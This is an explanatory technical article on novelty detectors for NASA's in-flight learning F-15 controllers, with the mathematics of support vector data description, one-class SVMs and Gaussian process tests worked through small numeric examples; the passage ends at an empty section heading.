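# Novelty detection for flight controllers that learn in flight

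## How an adaptive flight controller works and where the monitor sits

A flight controller is the computer program that turns a pilot's stick and pedal movements into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces. Ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft, and a rudder yaws it left or right. Elevators at the tail, or whole moving tailplanes called stabilators on many fighters, pitch the nose up or down. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during flight, usually so that the pilot can keep control after damage. Its behaviour then depends on data that arrive in flight, and nobody can test it on all possible data beforehand. One proposed safeguard is a novelty detector, a program that scores how far a new data point lies from the data it was fitted to. NASA built two adaptive controllers for a modified F-15 fighter in the early 2000s, and a group at West Virginia University developed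 a novelty detector for the first of them.

Flight controllers of every kind work by feedback. Sensors measure, say, the pitch rate in degrees per second. The controller subtracts this from the pitch rate that the stick position calls for, multiplies the difference by a number called a gain, and moves the stabilators accordingly. If the gain is too small the aircraft responds sluggishly; if it is too large the nose overshoots and may oscillate. The right gain depends on how strongly the aircraft reacts to its surfaces, which engineers describe, for small motions, with a linear equation:

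ẋ = A x + B u

Here x is the aircraft's state (pitch rate, angle of attack and so on), ẋ is the rate at which that state changes, and u is the set of control surface deflections. The entries of A come from the stability derivatives, which measure how forces and moments change with the aircraft's own motion. The entries of B come from the control derivatives, which measure how forces and moments change with the control surface deflections. One stability derivative, Cmα, recurs throughout the F-15 work. It measures how the pitching moment changes with angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When Cmα is negative, a gust that lifts the nose also produces a moment that pushes it back down.

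### Gain scheduling and its limits

The derivatives vary with speed and altitude, and quickly near the speed of sound, so one set of gains rarely suits a whole flight. The standard remedy is gain scheduling. Engineers choose a grid of flight conditions, work out A and B at each, design gains for each, and store the gains in a table. In flight, the software reads the current Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound) and altitude, and interpolates between the nearest entries. A gain-scheduled controller still counts as a conventional controller because the same flight condition always returns the same gains, so the controller isn't learning.

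The table can't account for damage because it is indexed only by flight condition. If half an aileron breaks off, Mach number and altitude stay the same, so the software keeps looking up gains for an intact aircraft. Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, sort such events by the matrix they change. Bent wings and lost aerodynamic surfaces change A, and jammed control surfaces change B.

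How much this matters depends on the size of the change. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, writes that a well-designed conventional controller stays stable over a fairly large range of changes in the aircraft, but its performance degrades as the changes become more extreme. His example of a change beyond that range is from 1984, when a shift in wing-sweep angle without the matching transfer of fuel sent an aircraft out of control. NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) calls a fixed control system "virtually worthless" after a major failure, but it is a fact sheet for the public, and the chief engineer's more measured account is the better guide.

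The Intelligent Flight Control System project aimed to extend that range with online learning, which continues after the system goes into operation. Its test aircraft was an F-15B with canards (small extra surfaces ahead of the wing) and four parallel digital flight-control channels. Technicians had removed every mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces, so software could change how the aircraft responded and simulate a failure without damaging the aircraft.

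### The first design: learning a correction to a model

The first F-15 design is an indirect adaptive controller, which corrects a model of the aircraft and then derives its gains from the corrected model. *Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control* (Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak, 2003) describes the controller's four parts.

The process starts with a neural network that engineers train before flight. They use wind-tunnel data to train it to output 26 stability and control derivatives for a given flight condition and set of surface positions. It does not learn in flight. Williams, in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, compares it to a table look-up, with the advantage that it needs little memory. The training data mistakenly described an F-15 with square engine nozzles, while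 the test aircraft had round ones, and pilots who flew with the network in 1999 noticed poorer handling in pitch. When the project resumed in 2001, the team chose not to retrain the network, so the error became a test of whether the learning parts of the controller could detect and correct it.

A second estimate of the same derivatives comes from real-time parameter identification, which calculates them from the aircraft's measured response. The software keeps a buffer of the last 10 seconds of flight and correlates surface movements with the motion that followed. This only works when the surfaces move enough. In smooth flight the estimates become erratic, so the software applies four tests before it marks a value as valid:

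- the standard error of the estimate is small enough;
- so is its relative error;
- the aircraft has moved enough about the axis in question;
- the estimate has passed the standard-error test for a set number of frames.

Another weakness is that the software estimates only 13 of the 26 derivatives and takes the other 13 from the pre-trained network. It does this because several surfaces on this aircraft move together, which makes their separate effects hard to tell apart. If the pre-trained values are wrong, the estimated ones shift to compensate. Hageman and colleagues accept this because the model as a whole still fits.

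The third part, a dynamic cell structure network (DCS), stores the difference between the two estimates. For each valid derivative the training value is

Δ = (identified value) − (pre-trained value, averaged over the same 10 seconds)

and the DCS records Δ together with the average flight condition of that window. At every later moment the software recalls a Δ for the current flight condition and adds it to the current pre-trained value. The correction thus survives periods of smooth flight in which identification yields nothing usable.

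A DCS is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each node has a position in the space of inputs (Mach number, angle of attack, altitude and so on) and holds a stored output. When a training point arrives, the software moves the closest node part of the way towards it and moves the neighbouring nodes by a smaller amount. In its simplest form this rule, named after Teuvo Kohonen, is w ← w + ε(x − w), where w is the node's position, x the new point and ε a small step size. A second rule, named after Donald Hebb, strengthens the edge between the two nodes closest to the point and weakens unused edges. Where the error stays large, the software inserts a new node, so the network becomes densest where the derivatives change fastest. The F-15 version used five separate networks, one for each of the three moments and one each for side force and normal force, because a single large network had trained too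 slowly and had let one axis disturb another.

The last part is the controller, called the stochastic optimal feedforward and feedback technique. It uses the corrected derivatives to rebuild its model of the aircraft, then recalculates its feedback gains from that model.

Hageman and colleagues demonstrated the sequence in a simulator. The pilot made a doublet in pitch (a quick push and pull on the stick) with the aircraft intact, and the pitch rate followed the command fairly closely. At 5 seconds the experimenters altered Cmα, and the next doublet tracked poorly. They switched learning on at 10 seconds, and the pilot made doublets in pitch, roll and yaw to provide data for the identification. After 20 seconds a final pitch doublet matched the command better than the first one had, because the network had also corrected the nozzle error. This was a single case at nearly constant speed and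 altitude, and the pilot made the training manoeuvres deliberately. In the 2003 flights that Williams reports, NASA recorded the learned corrections but did not pass them to the controller.

### Two ways for the network to learn

The DCS can take in its data in two ways, which Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, call Type I and Type II learning. In Type I, every cycle of the control loop delivers one new data point and the network trains on it at once. In Type II, data points collect in a buffer and the network trains on the buffer. (This buffer is distinct from the 10 seconds of flight data that parameter identification uses further upstream.)

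The type of learning affects what a monitor has to catch. With Type I learning, a single corrupt reading can shift a node within one cycle, so the monitor has to react quickly, and it can follow the network's behaviour from one cycle to the next. With Type II learning, one bad point has less effect because the network learns from it along with the rest of the buffer. But the network responds later, and for a while after a failure the buffer holds data from both the intact and the damaged aircraft. Liu, Cukic and colleagues therefore check the network differently in each mode. For Type I they test whether learning is settling down, and for Type II they compute a confidence measure for each output. A novelty detector on the incoming data can be used with either mode.

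### The second design: correcting the command directly

The second F-15 design dispenses with parameter identification. It is a direct adaptive controller, which in NASA's summary of the design means that it reduces the error between desired and actual response without any regard to the cause. (The 2002 fact sheet applies "direct" to the first design and, in one place, "indirect" to the second; the engineering papers use the words the other way round, as here.)

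Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues, in *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft* (2006), set out the calculation, which runs 80 times a second. Taking the pitch axis:

1. A reference model converts the stick position into a desired pitch rate q_ref and a desired pitch acceleration. The model represents an aircraft that pilots would find pleasant to fly.
2. The controller computes the tracking error, q_err = q_ref − q, where q is the measured pitch rate.
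3. It forms an acceleration command U from three terms: the desired acceleration, the error times a gain, and the accumulated error times another gain.
4. It subtracts the network's correction, U_ad, to get the final command U − U_ad.
5. Dynamic inversion turns this into surface deflections. The controller holds a simplified model of the aircraft, subtracts the acceleration that the aircraft's present motion already produces, and multiplies the remainder by the inverse of B.

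On an intact aircraft, the simplified model is accurate enough for ordinary feedback to correct the remaining error. After damage, the controller is inverting a model that no longer matches the aircraft, so the tracking error grows and the network's correction has to compensate.

That correction comes from a Sigma-Pi network, named for summing (Σ) the products (Π) of its inputs and their weights. The correction is U_ad = WᵀB_a, where B_a is a list of terms formed from commands, sensor readings and a constant, and W is the list of weights. At each step the software changes W by −G · U_err · B_a · dt, where G sets the learning speed, U_err combines the current and accumulated tracking error, and dt is 0.0125 seconds. A damping term keeps the weights from growing without limit. If G is too large, the output spikes before the weights settle. Pitch, roll and yaw have separate networks, with seven,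 six and ten inputs respectively. The Sigma-Pi network was one of three candidates that Perhinschi, Burken and colleagues tried with this controller in *Performance Comparison of Different Neural Augmentation*.

The team simplified the network further for flight. A full network of this family also multiplies its inputs with one another, but Bosworth reports that the flown version left those products out, which made learning faster and the analysis simpler. The flown network is a weighted sum, so a weight w on the tracking error changes the effective gain on that error from K to K − w. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, the project's pilots and engineers, similarly describe the network as software that alters the flight control gains based on measured response.

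The team also gave the learning rule a dead zone, so that small errors don't change the weights. They set its limit at 120 percent of the errors recorded during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator with no failure present. This is already a crude comparison with normal flight, one signal at a time. But unusually large errors switch learning on, which is the opposite of what a protective filter would do.

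### Novelty, failure and transient

A data point is a novelty if its score exceeds a threshold, meaning that it lies too far from the normal data used to build the detector. A novelty does not necessarily mean that something is wrong with the aircraft. A failure is a lasting change in the aircraft or its sensors, such as a jammed stabilator or a missing piece of aileron. A transient is a short disturbance, such as sensor noise or a gust, that causes no lasting damage.

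These categories overlap. A healthy aircraft flying at a speed absent from the normal data produces novelties without any failure. A control surface that jams close to its usual position may produce hardly any novelty, even though it has failed. A gust and a broken aileron can look alike in their first fraction of a second. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* separates transients from failures by how long the novelty lasts and how large it is. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult, because it takes time to tell that a disturbance is transient, but a severe one requires a quick response.

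### Where the detector can stand

In the first F-15 design, the obvious place for the monitor is just ahead of the DCS, after the two estimates of the derivatives have been compared. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues put a detector there that examines one frame of data at a time. For the network they tested, a frame consists of seven numbers: four sensor readings, including Mach number, angle of attack and altitude, and three derivative errors, each the difference between the identified and the pre-trained value. When a frame is novel, the detector can warn the pilot or another program without changing the data, withhold the frame from the network, or let the network learn from it.

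The DCS is meant to learn the discrepancies that damage creates, and those discrepancies are novel, so holding back every novel frame would defeat the controller's purpose. The filter in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* keeps transients out of the network but admits the data that follow a real failure. Holding frames back until the software can rule out a transient delays adaptation on an aircraft that may be hard to fly, but admitting them sooner risks training the network on noise.

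A detector can also monitor the network's outputs, between the learner and the controller. There it can respond to faults that arise inside the network even when the incoming data look normal, but by then the network has already learned from whatever it received. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues propose detectors on both the inputs and the outputs, and safety monitors that keep unsafe gain adjustments from reaching the controller. Other output checks measure confidence instead of novelty. *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system* (Liu, 2005) gives each DCS output a validity index that drops where training data were sparse. For the second design, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues calculate a statistical interval around the Sigma-Pi correction. In their simulation, the interval widened after a canard failure and narrowed again as the network adapted.

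The safeguards that NASA built into the F-15's software were simpler. Williams reports that the safety monitor in the first design compared combined derivative values with limits stored in a table, and disengaged the research system after one large violation or a run of smaller ones. Burken and Larson describe a limiter in the second design that restricted the size and rate of change of the network's commands. The limiter could send a flag that stopped learning, and if the violation persisted, it returned the aircraft to its conventional mode over one second. Both safeguards used fixed limits that engineers chose in advance, not a learned description of normal flight.

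The second design does not identify parameters, so it produces no derivative errors for a novelty detector to inspect. A detector at the input would have to use the tracking errors and sensor readings, which change with every movement of the stick.

### Why the detector learns from normal flight only

An aircraft can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of each and train a classifier to tell them from normal flight, which would be the most direct way to recognise failures. A single stabilator can jam at any angle within its travel, at any speed and altitude, during any manoeuvre, and alone or together with other damage. Each combination alters the derivatives differently. NASA's plan for the second design sampled five cases for one surface, with the right stabilator held at its trim position or at 2 or 4 degrees to either side. The plan ruled out real control-surface failures.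 Software would imitate failures instead, and only those that the pilot and the structure could safely tolerate. Flight data will therefore be scarcest for the most dangerous kinds of damage, and simulated data for them depend on an aerodynamic model that may be inaccurate once the aircraft is damaged.

Normal flight, by contrast, produces plenty of data. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues therefore chose a one-class classifier. Engineers fit it to normal data alone, and it treats anything outside the boundary of that data as novel. It needs no list of failures, but it cannot identify which failure has occurred. Its accuracy depends heavily on where it draws the boundary.

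## The mathematics of one-class and kernel detectors

The simplest boundary around normal data is a sphere centred on their mean. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (Hussein and Anwar, 2025) describes a detector that sets the sphere's radius to the distance from the mean to the farthest training point and treats everything outside as novel. This detector works poorly when the data are unevenly spread. Suppose three training points lie at 0 and one at 1. Their mean is 0.25 and the farthest point is 0.75 away, so the sphere, which in one dimension is an interval, runs from −0.5 to 1 even though there are no data below 0. A sphere centred at 0.5 would cover the same points with a radius of 0.5.

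*Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (Tax and Duin, 1999) proposed looking for that smaller sphere directly. The method is now called support vector data description (SVDD), and Liu and colleagues fitted it to the F-15 simulator data.

### The smallest sphere

In its strict form, the problem is to find a centre a and a radius R that make R² as small as possible while every training point lies inside. Liu and colleagues state it this way. The drawback is that one corrupt reading in the training data can stretch the sphere, so the usual version lets some points stay outside at a price. Chang, Lee and Lin write it as follows:

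minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ
subject to |φ(xᵢ) − a|² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0, for every training point xᵢ

Here φ(x) is the data point x after a mapping into another space, though for now it can simply be x. The slack variable ξᵢ is the amount by which a point's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², and it is zero for points inside the sphere. The penalty C sets the weight given to this slack. The larger C is, the more the optimization favours enlarging the sphere over leaving outlying points outside.

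To solve the problem, one attaches a number called a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint: αᵢ ≥ 0 to the distance constraint and βᵢ ≥ 0 to the constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0. This gives a single expression:

L = R² + C Σ ξᵢ − Σ αᵢ (R² + ξᵢ − |φ(xᵢ) − a|²) − Σ βᵢ ξᵢ

At the solution, the derivatives of L with respect to R², a and each ξᵢ are all zero. Each derivative yields one fact:

- from R²: Σ αᵢ = 1;
- from a: a = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ), so the centre is a weighted average of the training points;
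- from ξᵢ: αᵢ + βᵢ = C, so no weight αᵢ can exceed C.

Putting these back into L removes R, a and the slack variables, and leaves a problem in the weights alone, the dual problem:

maximise Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)
subject to Σ αᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C

Chang and colleagues explain that Tax and Duin preferred to solve the dual because the centre a may have a very large number of coordinates after the mapping, whereas the dual has one unknown per training point.

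The weights also show where each training point lies. A multiplier is zero unless its constraint is tight, so a point strictly inside the sphere has αᵢ = 0. A point with a weight between 0 and C lies on the surface, and any point outside has αᵢ = C. Only the points with non-zero weights, called support vectors, determine the centre, and the software can discard the rest after fitting.

The penalty C must be at least 1/N, because the N weights are each capped at C and must add up to 1. When C is above 1, the cap never takes effect, and the solution is the strict sphere again.

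### Bending the boundary with a kernel

A plain sphere fits flight data poorly. In level flight, an aircraft needs a smaller angle of attack the faster it flies, so normal combinations of speed and angle of attack lie along a curved band. A sphere large enough to contain the band also contains combinations that never occur in level flight, such as high speed with a high angle of attack.

The dual problem offers a way round this, because the data enter it only through inner products φ(x)·φ(y). A kernel is a function K(x,y) that returns this inner product directly, so nobody has to calculate φ. Liu and colleagues chose the Gaussian kernel:

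K(x,y) = exp(−|x − y|²/s²)

The kernel width s is the distance over which two points count as similar. Identical points have a kernel value of 1, points s apart about 0.37, and points 3s apart about 0.0001. Because the distance combines all seven numbers in an F-15 frame, engineers need to put them on comparable scales first, or altitude in feet would dominate Mach number. The sphere is still a sphere in the mapped space, but in the original coordinates its surface can follow a curved band or break into separate pieces.

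The novelty score of a new point z is its squared distance from the centre in the mapped space:

score(z) = K(z,z) − 2 Σ αᵢ K(z,xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ,xⱼ)

With a Gaussian kernel the first term is always 1. The last term is |a|², the squared length of the centre, which the software computes once after fitting. Only the middle term changes from frame to frame, and it requires one kernel evaluation per support vector. The basic test accepts z as normal if its score is at most R², which is the score of any support vector on the surface. Liu and colleagues note that engineers can instead set the threshold at another distance from the centre, that a larger distance gives fewer detections, and that such a threshold needs testing on each kind of data.

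### An example with two training points

Take training points 0 and 1 and a kernel width of 1. The kernel value between the two points is e⁻¹, or about 0.368. The dual problem is then to maximise

1 − (α₁² + α₂² + 0.736 α₁α₂), with α₁ + α₂ = 1.

Swapping the two points changes nothing, and the expression has only one maximum, so both weights are 1/2. The squared length of the centre is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.368)/4 = 0.684, and the score becomes

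score(z) = 1.684 − K(z,0) − K(z,1).

Both training points are support vectors on the surface, so R² is the score at 0, which is 1.684 − 1 − 0.368 = 0.316. At 0.5 both kernel values are 0.779, so the score is 0.126 and the detector accepts the point. At 2 the kernel values are 0.018 and 0.368, so the score is 1.298 and the detector rejects the point.

With R² as the threshold, the accepted region is the interval from 0 to 1. The smallest sphere leaves no margin beyond the outermost training points, so even 1.1, which scores 0.396, counts as novel.

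Adding a third training point at 5, to represent a corrupt reading, shows what the slack variables do. Under the strict rule, the weights become 0.297, 0.297 and 0.406. The corrupt point gets the largest weight because no other training point is near it, and the detector now accepts 5 as normal. Setting C to 0.35 caps that weight and raises the other two to 0.325. The point at 5 then scores 0.711, above the R² of 0.522, so the detector correctly rejects it even though it is in the training data. Both fits still accept the interval from 0 to 1 as normal.

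The example also shows a weakness of the Gaussian kernel, which is that the score levels off far from the data. With the same two training points, a new point at 3 scores 1.666, and points at 10 and 100 both score 1.684. At those distances both kernel values are practically zero, and the score can't rise above 1 + |a|². A plain sphere around the same data has no such ceiling, since its score grows with the square of the distance, from 2.25 at 2 to 90.25 at 10. The kernel makes the boundary flexible, but far outside that boundary the score is a poor measure of how extreme a reading is. This matters for any monitor that uses the size of a novelty to separate a gust from a broken aileron, as *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* proposes. When both events score close to the ceiling, the monitor can distinguish them only by their duration.

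### The one-class support vector machine

Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, arrived at a similar detector from a different starting point. They look for a function that is positive where the normal data lie and negative elsewhere. Geometrically, the function is a plane in the mapped space that separates the data from the origin with as much room as possible:

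minimise ½|w|² − ρ + (1/(νN)) Σ ξᵢ
subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The vector w gives the plane's direction, ρ its offset, and N is the number of training points. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, takes over the role of C. A new point z is normal if w·φ(z) is at least ρ. The same steps as before give w = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ) and this dual problem:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ,xⱼ)
subject to Σ αᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νN)

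The dual of SVDD contains one term that the dual of the one-class SVM does not, Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ,xᵢ). If K(x,x) is the same for every x, as it is for the Gaussian kernel, that term is constant because the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Maximising the SVDD objective is then equivalent to minimising the double sum Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ,xⱼ), and with C = 1/(νN) the two problems have the same solution.

The boundaries also match. Since K(x,x) = 1, every mapped point lies on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and the smaller SVDD sphere and the plane cut the same cap out of its surface. In the two-point example, ρ is 0.684. The point 0.5 passes with w·φ = 0.779, and the point 2 fails with 0.193, as before. With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods therefore differ only in notation, and anything proved for one holds for the other. They can disagree with a polynomial kernel, because K(x,x) then grows with the size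 of x.

The reason to write the penalty as ν is that it has a direct meaning. Every training point outside the boundary has the maximum weight, 1/(νN). If m points lie outside, their weights add up to m/(νN), which can't exceed 1, so m/N is at most ν. On the other side, no support vector weighs more than 1/(νN) and together they must weigh 1, so there are at least νN of them. Hence ν is

- an upper bound on the fraction of training points outside the boundary;
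- a lower bound on the fraction of training points that are support vectors.

Liu and colleagues recorded 800 frames of simulated normal flight for one of their fits. With ν = 0.01 and that many frames, no weight could exceed 0.125, at most 8 frames would lie outside the boundary, and at least 8 would be support vectors.

Many later papers modify one part of this derivation. Hussein and Anwar describe versions that weight each training point by the density of the data around it, which shifts the sphere towards dense regions, and others that penalise slack non-linearly. Deep SVDD replaces the fixed kernel with a mapping learned by a neural network. Tax and Duin's *Support Vector Data Description* (2004) already allowed for a few negative examples, which tighten the boundary where engineers have failure data. These methods still need tuning, and Hussein and Anwar list sensitivity to the parameters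 and poor adaptation when the data change over time among the field's persistent problems.

### What the stored points cannot reproduce

Another kernel test comes from research on adaptive controllers themselves. It asks how much of a new point a set of stored points can account for. In the mapped space, one takes the combination of stored points that comes closest to φ(x) and measures what is left over:

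γ(x) = min over c of |φ(x) − Σ cᵢ φ(xᵢ)|²

The best coefficients are c = K⁻¹k. K without brackets stands for the matrix of kernel values among the stored points, and k for the list of kernel values between x and each of them. Substituting these coefficients gives

γ(x) = K(x,x) − kᵀK⁻¹k.

Chowdhary, Kingravi and colleagues call this the kernel linear independence test in *Bayesian Nonparametric Adaptive Control using Gaussian Processes*. A stored point has γ = 0 because it reproduces itself. With a Gaussian kernel, a point far from every stored point has γ close to 1.

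With stored points 0 and 1 and s = 1, the point 0.5 has a coefficient of 0.569 on each stored point, so γ is 1 − 2 × 0.569 × 0.779, or about 0.113. The point 2 has coefficients of −0.135 on 0 and 0.418 on 1, and γ is about 0.849. The independence test chooses new coefficients for each point, and they can take any value, including negative ones. SVDD instead compares every new point with one fixed centre, whose weights are positive and add up to 1.

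The table compares the measures on the same two points. Its last column is the variance of a Gaussian process, with the noise variance set to 0.1 for illustration.

| New point | Plain sphere, squared distance from centre | SVDD score, Gaussian kernel | γ | Gaussian process variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.174 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.298 | 0.849 | 0.866 |
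| 3 | 6.25 | 1.666 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 90.25 | 1.684 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All three kernel measures level off far from the data, so γ is no better than the SVDD score at showing how extreme a reading is. Close to the data, SVDD and γ rank points differently. SVDD measures distance from the centre of the normal flight data, so it gives its lowest score to 0.5, the point nearest that centre. γ measures distance from the stored points, so it is lowest at those points and rises in the gap between them.

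### The link to Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Any finite set of the function's values follows a joint normal distribution, and the kernel gives the covariance between two values, so that nearby inputs have similar outputs. Chowdhary and colleagues use one to model the error in an adaptive controller's model of the aircraft. Its input z combines the aircraft's state with the control input. Each stored point pairs an input zᵢ with a measured error yᵢ that contains noise of variance ω². For a new input, the prediction has a mean and a variance:

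mean(z) = kᵀ(K + ω²I)⁻¹y
variance(z) = K(z,z) − kᵀ(K + ω²I)⁻¹k

I is the identity matrix and y is the list of measured errors. Setting ω² to zero turns the variance into γ. The independence test is therefore the uncertainty that would remain about the model error at z if all the stored measurements were exact. With noise, some uncertainty remains even at a stored point, which is why the table's last column starts at 0.090 and not at 0. (Chowdhary and colleagues write the kernel as exp(−|z − z'|²/2μ²), so their width μ corresponds to s/√2 here.)

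The formula for the variance, unlike the one for the mean, does not include the measured errors y. As long as the kernel and noise level stay fixed, the variance depends only on where the controller has collected data, so it can miss damage at first. Suppose part of an aileron breaks off while the aircraft's state and control input are ones for which the controller already has data. The measured error jumps, but γ and the variance both stay low until the aircraft's motion or the controller's response moves z to a region without data.

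The F-15 detector avoids this blind spot because its frames include derivative errors as well as sensor readings. An independence test on the same frames would also avoid it. The choice of variables in each data point can matter as much as the choice of kernel formula used to score it.

### Which points an adaptive controller stores

The adaptive controllers in this line of work compute their correction as a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels, W₁K(x,c₁) + W₂K(x,c₂) + …. Each kernel has a centre cᵢ, and learning adjusts the weights Wᵢ. Designers traditionally spread the centres over the range of states they expect. If the aircraft leaves that range, every kernel value falls towards zero, and so does the correction, whatever the weights are.

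Learning also stops. Kingravi, Chowdhary and colleagues (2011) show this in *A Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space Approach for the Online Update*, using persistent excitation, which requires signals to vary enough, within every time window of some fixed length, to determine all the weights. (The Hilbert space of the title is the space that φ maps into.) They prove that if the mapped state stays orthogonal to the mapped centres, the network's signals are not persistently exciting. A state very far from the centres comes close to that condition, so a pilot could move the stick vigorously there without the controller learning anything. *Budgeted Kernel Restructuring*, a summary by IVALab, the laboratory behind the method, states that excitation of the states is not equivalent to excitation of the network.

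Their remedy is to choose the centres in flight from the states that the aircraft actually visits. Chowdhary and colleagues set out the procedure for the Gaussian process version, which runs at each new measurement:

1. Compute γ for the new point.
2. If γ exceeds a tolerance, add the point to the store.
3. If the store is already full, delete a point first. One variant deletes the oldest. Another picks the point by comparing the current Gaussian process with versions that each lack one point.
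4. Recalculate the mean and variance, and use the mean as the correction to the controller's command.

The matrix K grows with every stored point, so limiting the store keeps the calculation fast enough for real-time control. Another way to limit the computation is to restrict where the aircraft may go. Orlando and colleagues (2025), who also study adaptive control in kernel spaces, note that tighter constraints on the trajectory demand more control effort, and suggest adjusting the constraint set to trade that effort against computing power.

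In the two-point example with a tolerance of 0.2, the controller would ignore 0.5 and store 2. After that, γ at 2 is zero, and γ at 3 falls from almost 1 to 0.847. This is desirable in a controller that has to learn how a damaged aircraft behaves, but it makes γ a poor alarm, because the store soon fills with data from after the failure and similar readings no longer count as novel. γ can also be high when the aircraft returns to normal conditions from earlier in the flight, if the software has deleted the points stored then. An SVDD detector fitted before take-off has neither problem, because its description of normal flight doesn't change.

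In these two papers, the evidence that choosing centres this way improves control comes from simulation. Kingravi and colleagues used an artificial unstable system with one angle to control and allowed 35 centres. They compared centres chosen online, all starting at zero, with centres spaced evenly over a range found in earlier trials. Online selection combined with concurrent learning, which trains on recorded data alongside current data, tracked the desired motion more closely than online selection alone or evenly spaced centres with concurrent learning.

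Chowdhary and colleagues simulated wing rock, a roll oscillation that affects fighters with highly swept wings, and allowed 100 stored points. When the commands kept the aircraft mostly within the expected range, a conventional layout of fixed centres did about as well as the Gaussian process in the long run but worse in the first seconds. When the commands took the aircraft outside that range, the fixed centres modelled the error significantly less well. The researchers chose the 100-point limit arbitrarily and say they were not trying to produce a finely tuned wing-rock controller.

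### What the proofs cover

The main theorems about the controllers bound the tracking error. Chowdhary and colleagues prove that its mean square eventually stays below a fixed bound, even though the model changes abruptly whenever the software adds or deletes a point. A smaller tolerance on γ shrinks the bound, because the stored points then make the model more accurate. Kingravi and colleagues prove that with concurrent learning, their network's tracking error and weight error both remain bounded, provided that the recorded data are varied enough to determine every weight.

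These results rest on assumptions that damage could break. In the Gaussian process paper, the model error must follow a Gaussian process, and the reference model's state must stay well inside the region where the equations hold. The designers must also know the sign of the control effectiveness, which is the direction in which each control input pushes the aircraft. The theorem would not cover a failure that reversed a control surface's effect. The bound also depends on constants that nobody knows in advance for a damaged aircraft, so even a finite bound could be too large for a pilot to cope with.

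The strongest results for these detectors concern how they fit the training data. Any local maximum of the dual problem is also a global maximum, and the ν bounds hold for any training set. However, these bounds apply only to training points. Extending them to a false-alarm rate in flight requires another assumption, usually that new normal frames are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training frames. The 800 frames that Liu and colleagues recorded cover 40 seconds of one simulated flight, at 20 frames a second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and 40 seconds covers very little of what a healthy F-15 can do, so excluding eight of the 800 frames would not imply a one percent false-alarm rate on the next flight.

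No theorem of this kind covers misses. The training data contain no failures, so nothing in the fit determines where the frames from a jammed stabilator will land. Small enough changes to a normal frame inside the boundary are guaranteed to go undetected. A Gaussian kernel value changes by at most about 0.86/s per unit of distance, and so does w·φ(z), because the weights add up to 1. If w·φ for a normal frame exceeds ρ by a margin m, every displacement shorter than about ms/0.86 leaves the frame inside the boundary. For the point 0.5 in the example, the margin is 0.095, which guarantees that shifts of less than about 0.11 in either direction go undetected. The detector actually misses shifts of up to 0.5 in either direction, because the accepted interval extends that far on each side.

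## How a detector's sensitivity is set

How often a detector fitted to normal data raises an alarm in flight depends on four settings: the kernel width, the share of training data allowed outside the boundary, the threshold on the novelty score, and the time a departure from normal must last before it counts. Each setting trades off false alarms against missed detections and delay. Even small error rates matter because a flight monitor makes tens of thousands of decisions an hour.

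### Kernel width

Narrowing the kernel shrinks the accepted region around each training point. The two-point example had training points at 0 and 1, and with s = 1 the detector accepted everything between them. With s = 0.25, the kernel value between the two points is e⁻¹⁶, which is practically zero. The squared length of the centre drops to 0.5, and the score becomes

score(z) = 1.5 − K(z,0) − K(z,1).

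R², the score at either training point, is now 0.5. At the midpoint both kernel values are e⁻⁴, or 0.018, so the score is about 1.463 and the detector rejects the midpoint. It accepts practically nothing except 0 and 1. The accepted interval splits in two once s falls below about 0.64. On an aircraft, this would mean false alarms at every flight condition slightly different from those in the training data. Misses become rarer and delays shorter, but only because the detector rejects almost everything.

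A kernel that is too wide causes misses. Suppose there is a third training point at 5, this time genuine normal data from another flight condition. With s = 1 and the strict sphere, a new point at 3 scores 1.380 against an R² of 0.594, so the detector rejects it. With s = 5, the training point at 1 lies inside the sphere and has zero weight, so the other two points reproduce the original two-point example at five times the scale. R² is again 0.316, and the point at 3 scores 0.134. The detector accepts it, although the nearest training point is two units away. If damage moved the aircraft's data into that gap, the detector would raise no alarm. A wider kernel also delays detection of a gradual failure, because the data take longer to leave the larger region.

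*Peak Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description* (Kakde, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2016) shows the same progression on 267 points in a banana shape. (The paper's kernel has 2s² where the one here has s², so the widths given here are the paper's multiplied by √2.) At a width of 0.14, every point was a support vector and the boundary was extremely jagged. As the width increased from about 0.57 to 1.56, the boundary followed the banana and the number of support vectors fell from 86 to 30. Above about 7, only three support vectors remained and the boundary no longer followed the shape.

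### The share of training data outside the boundary

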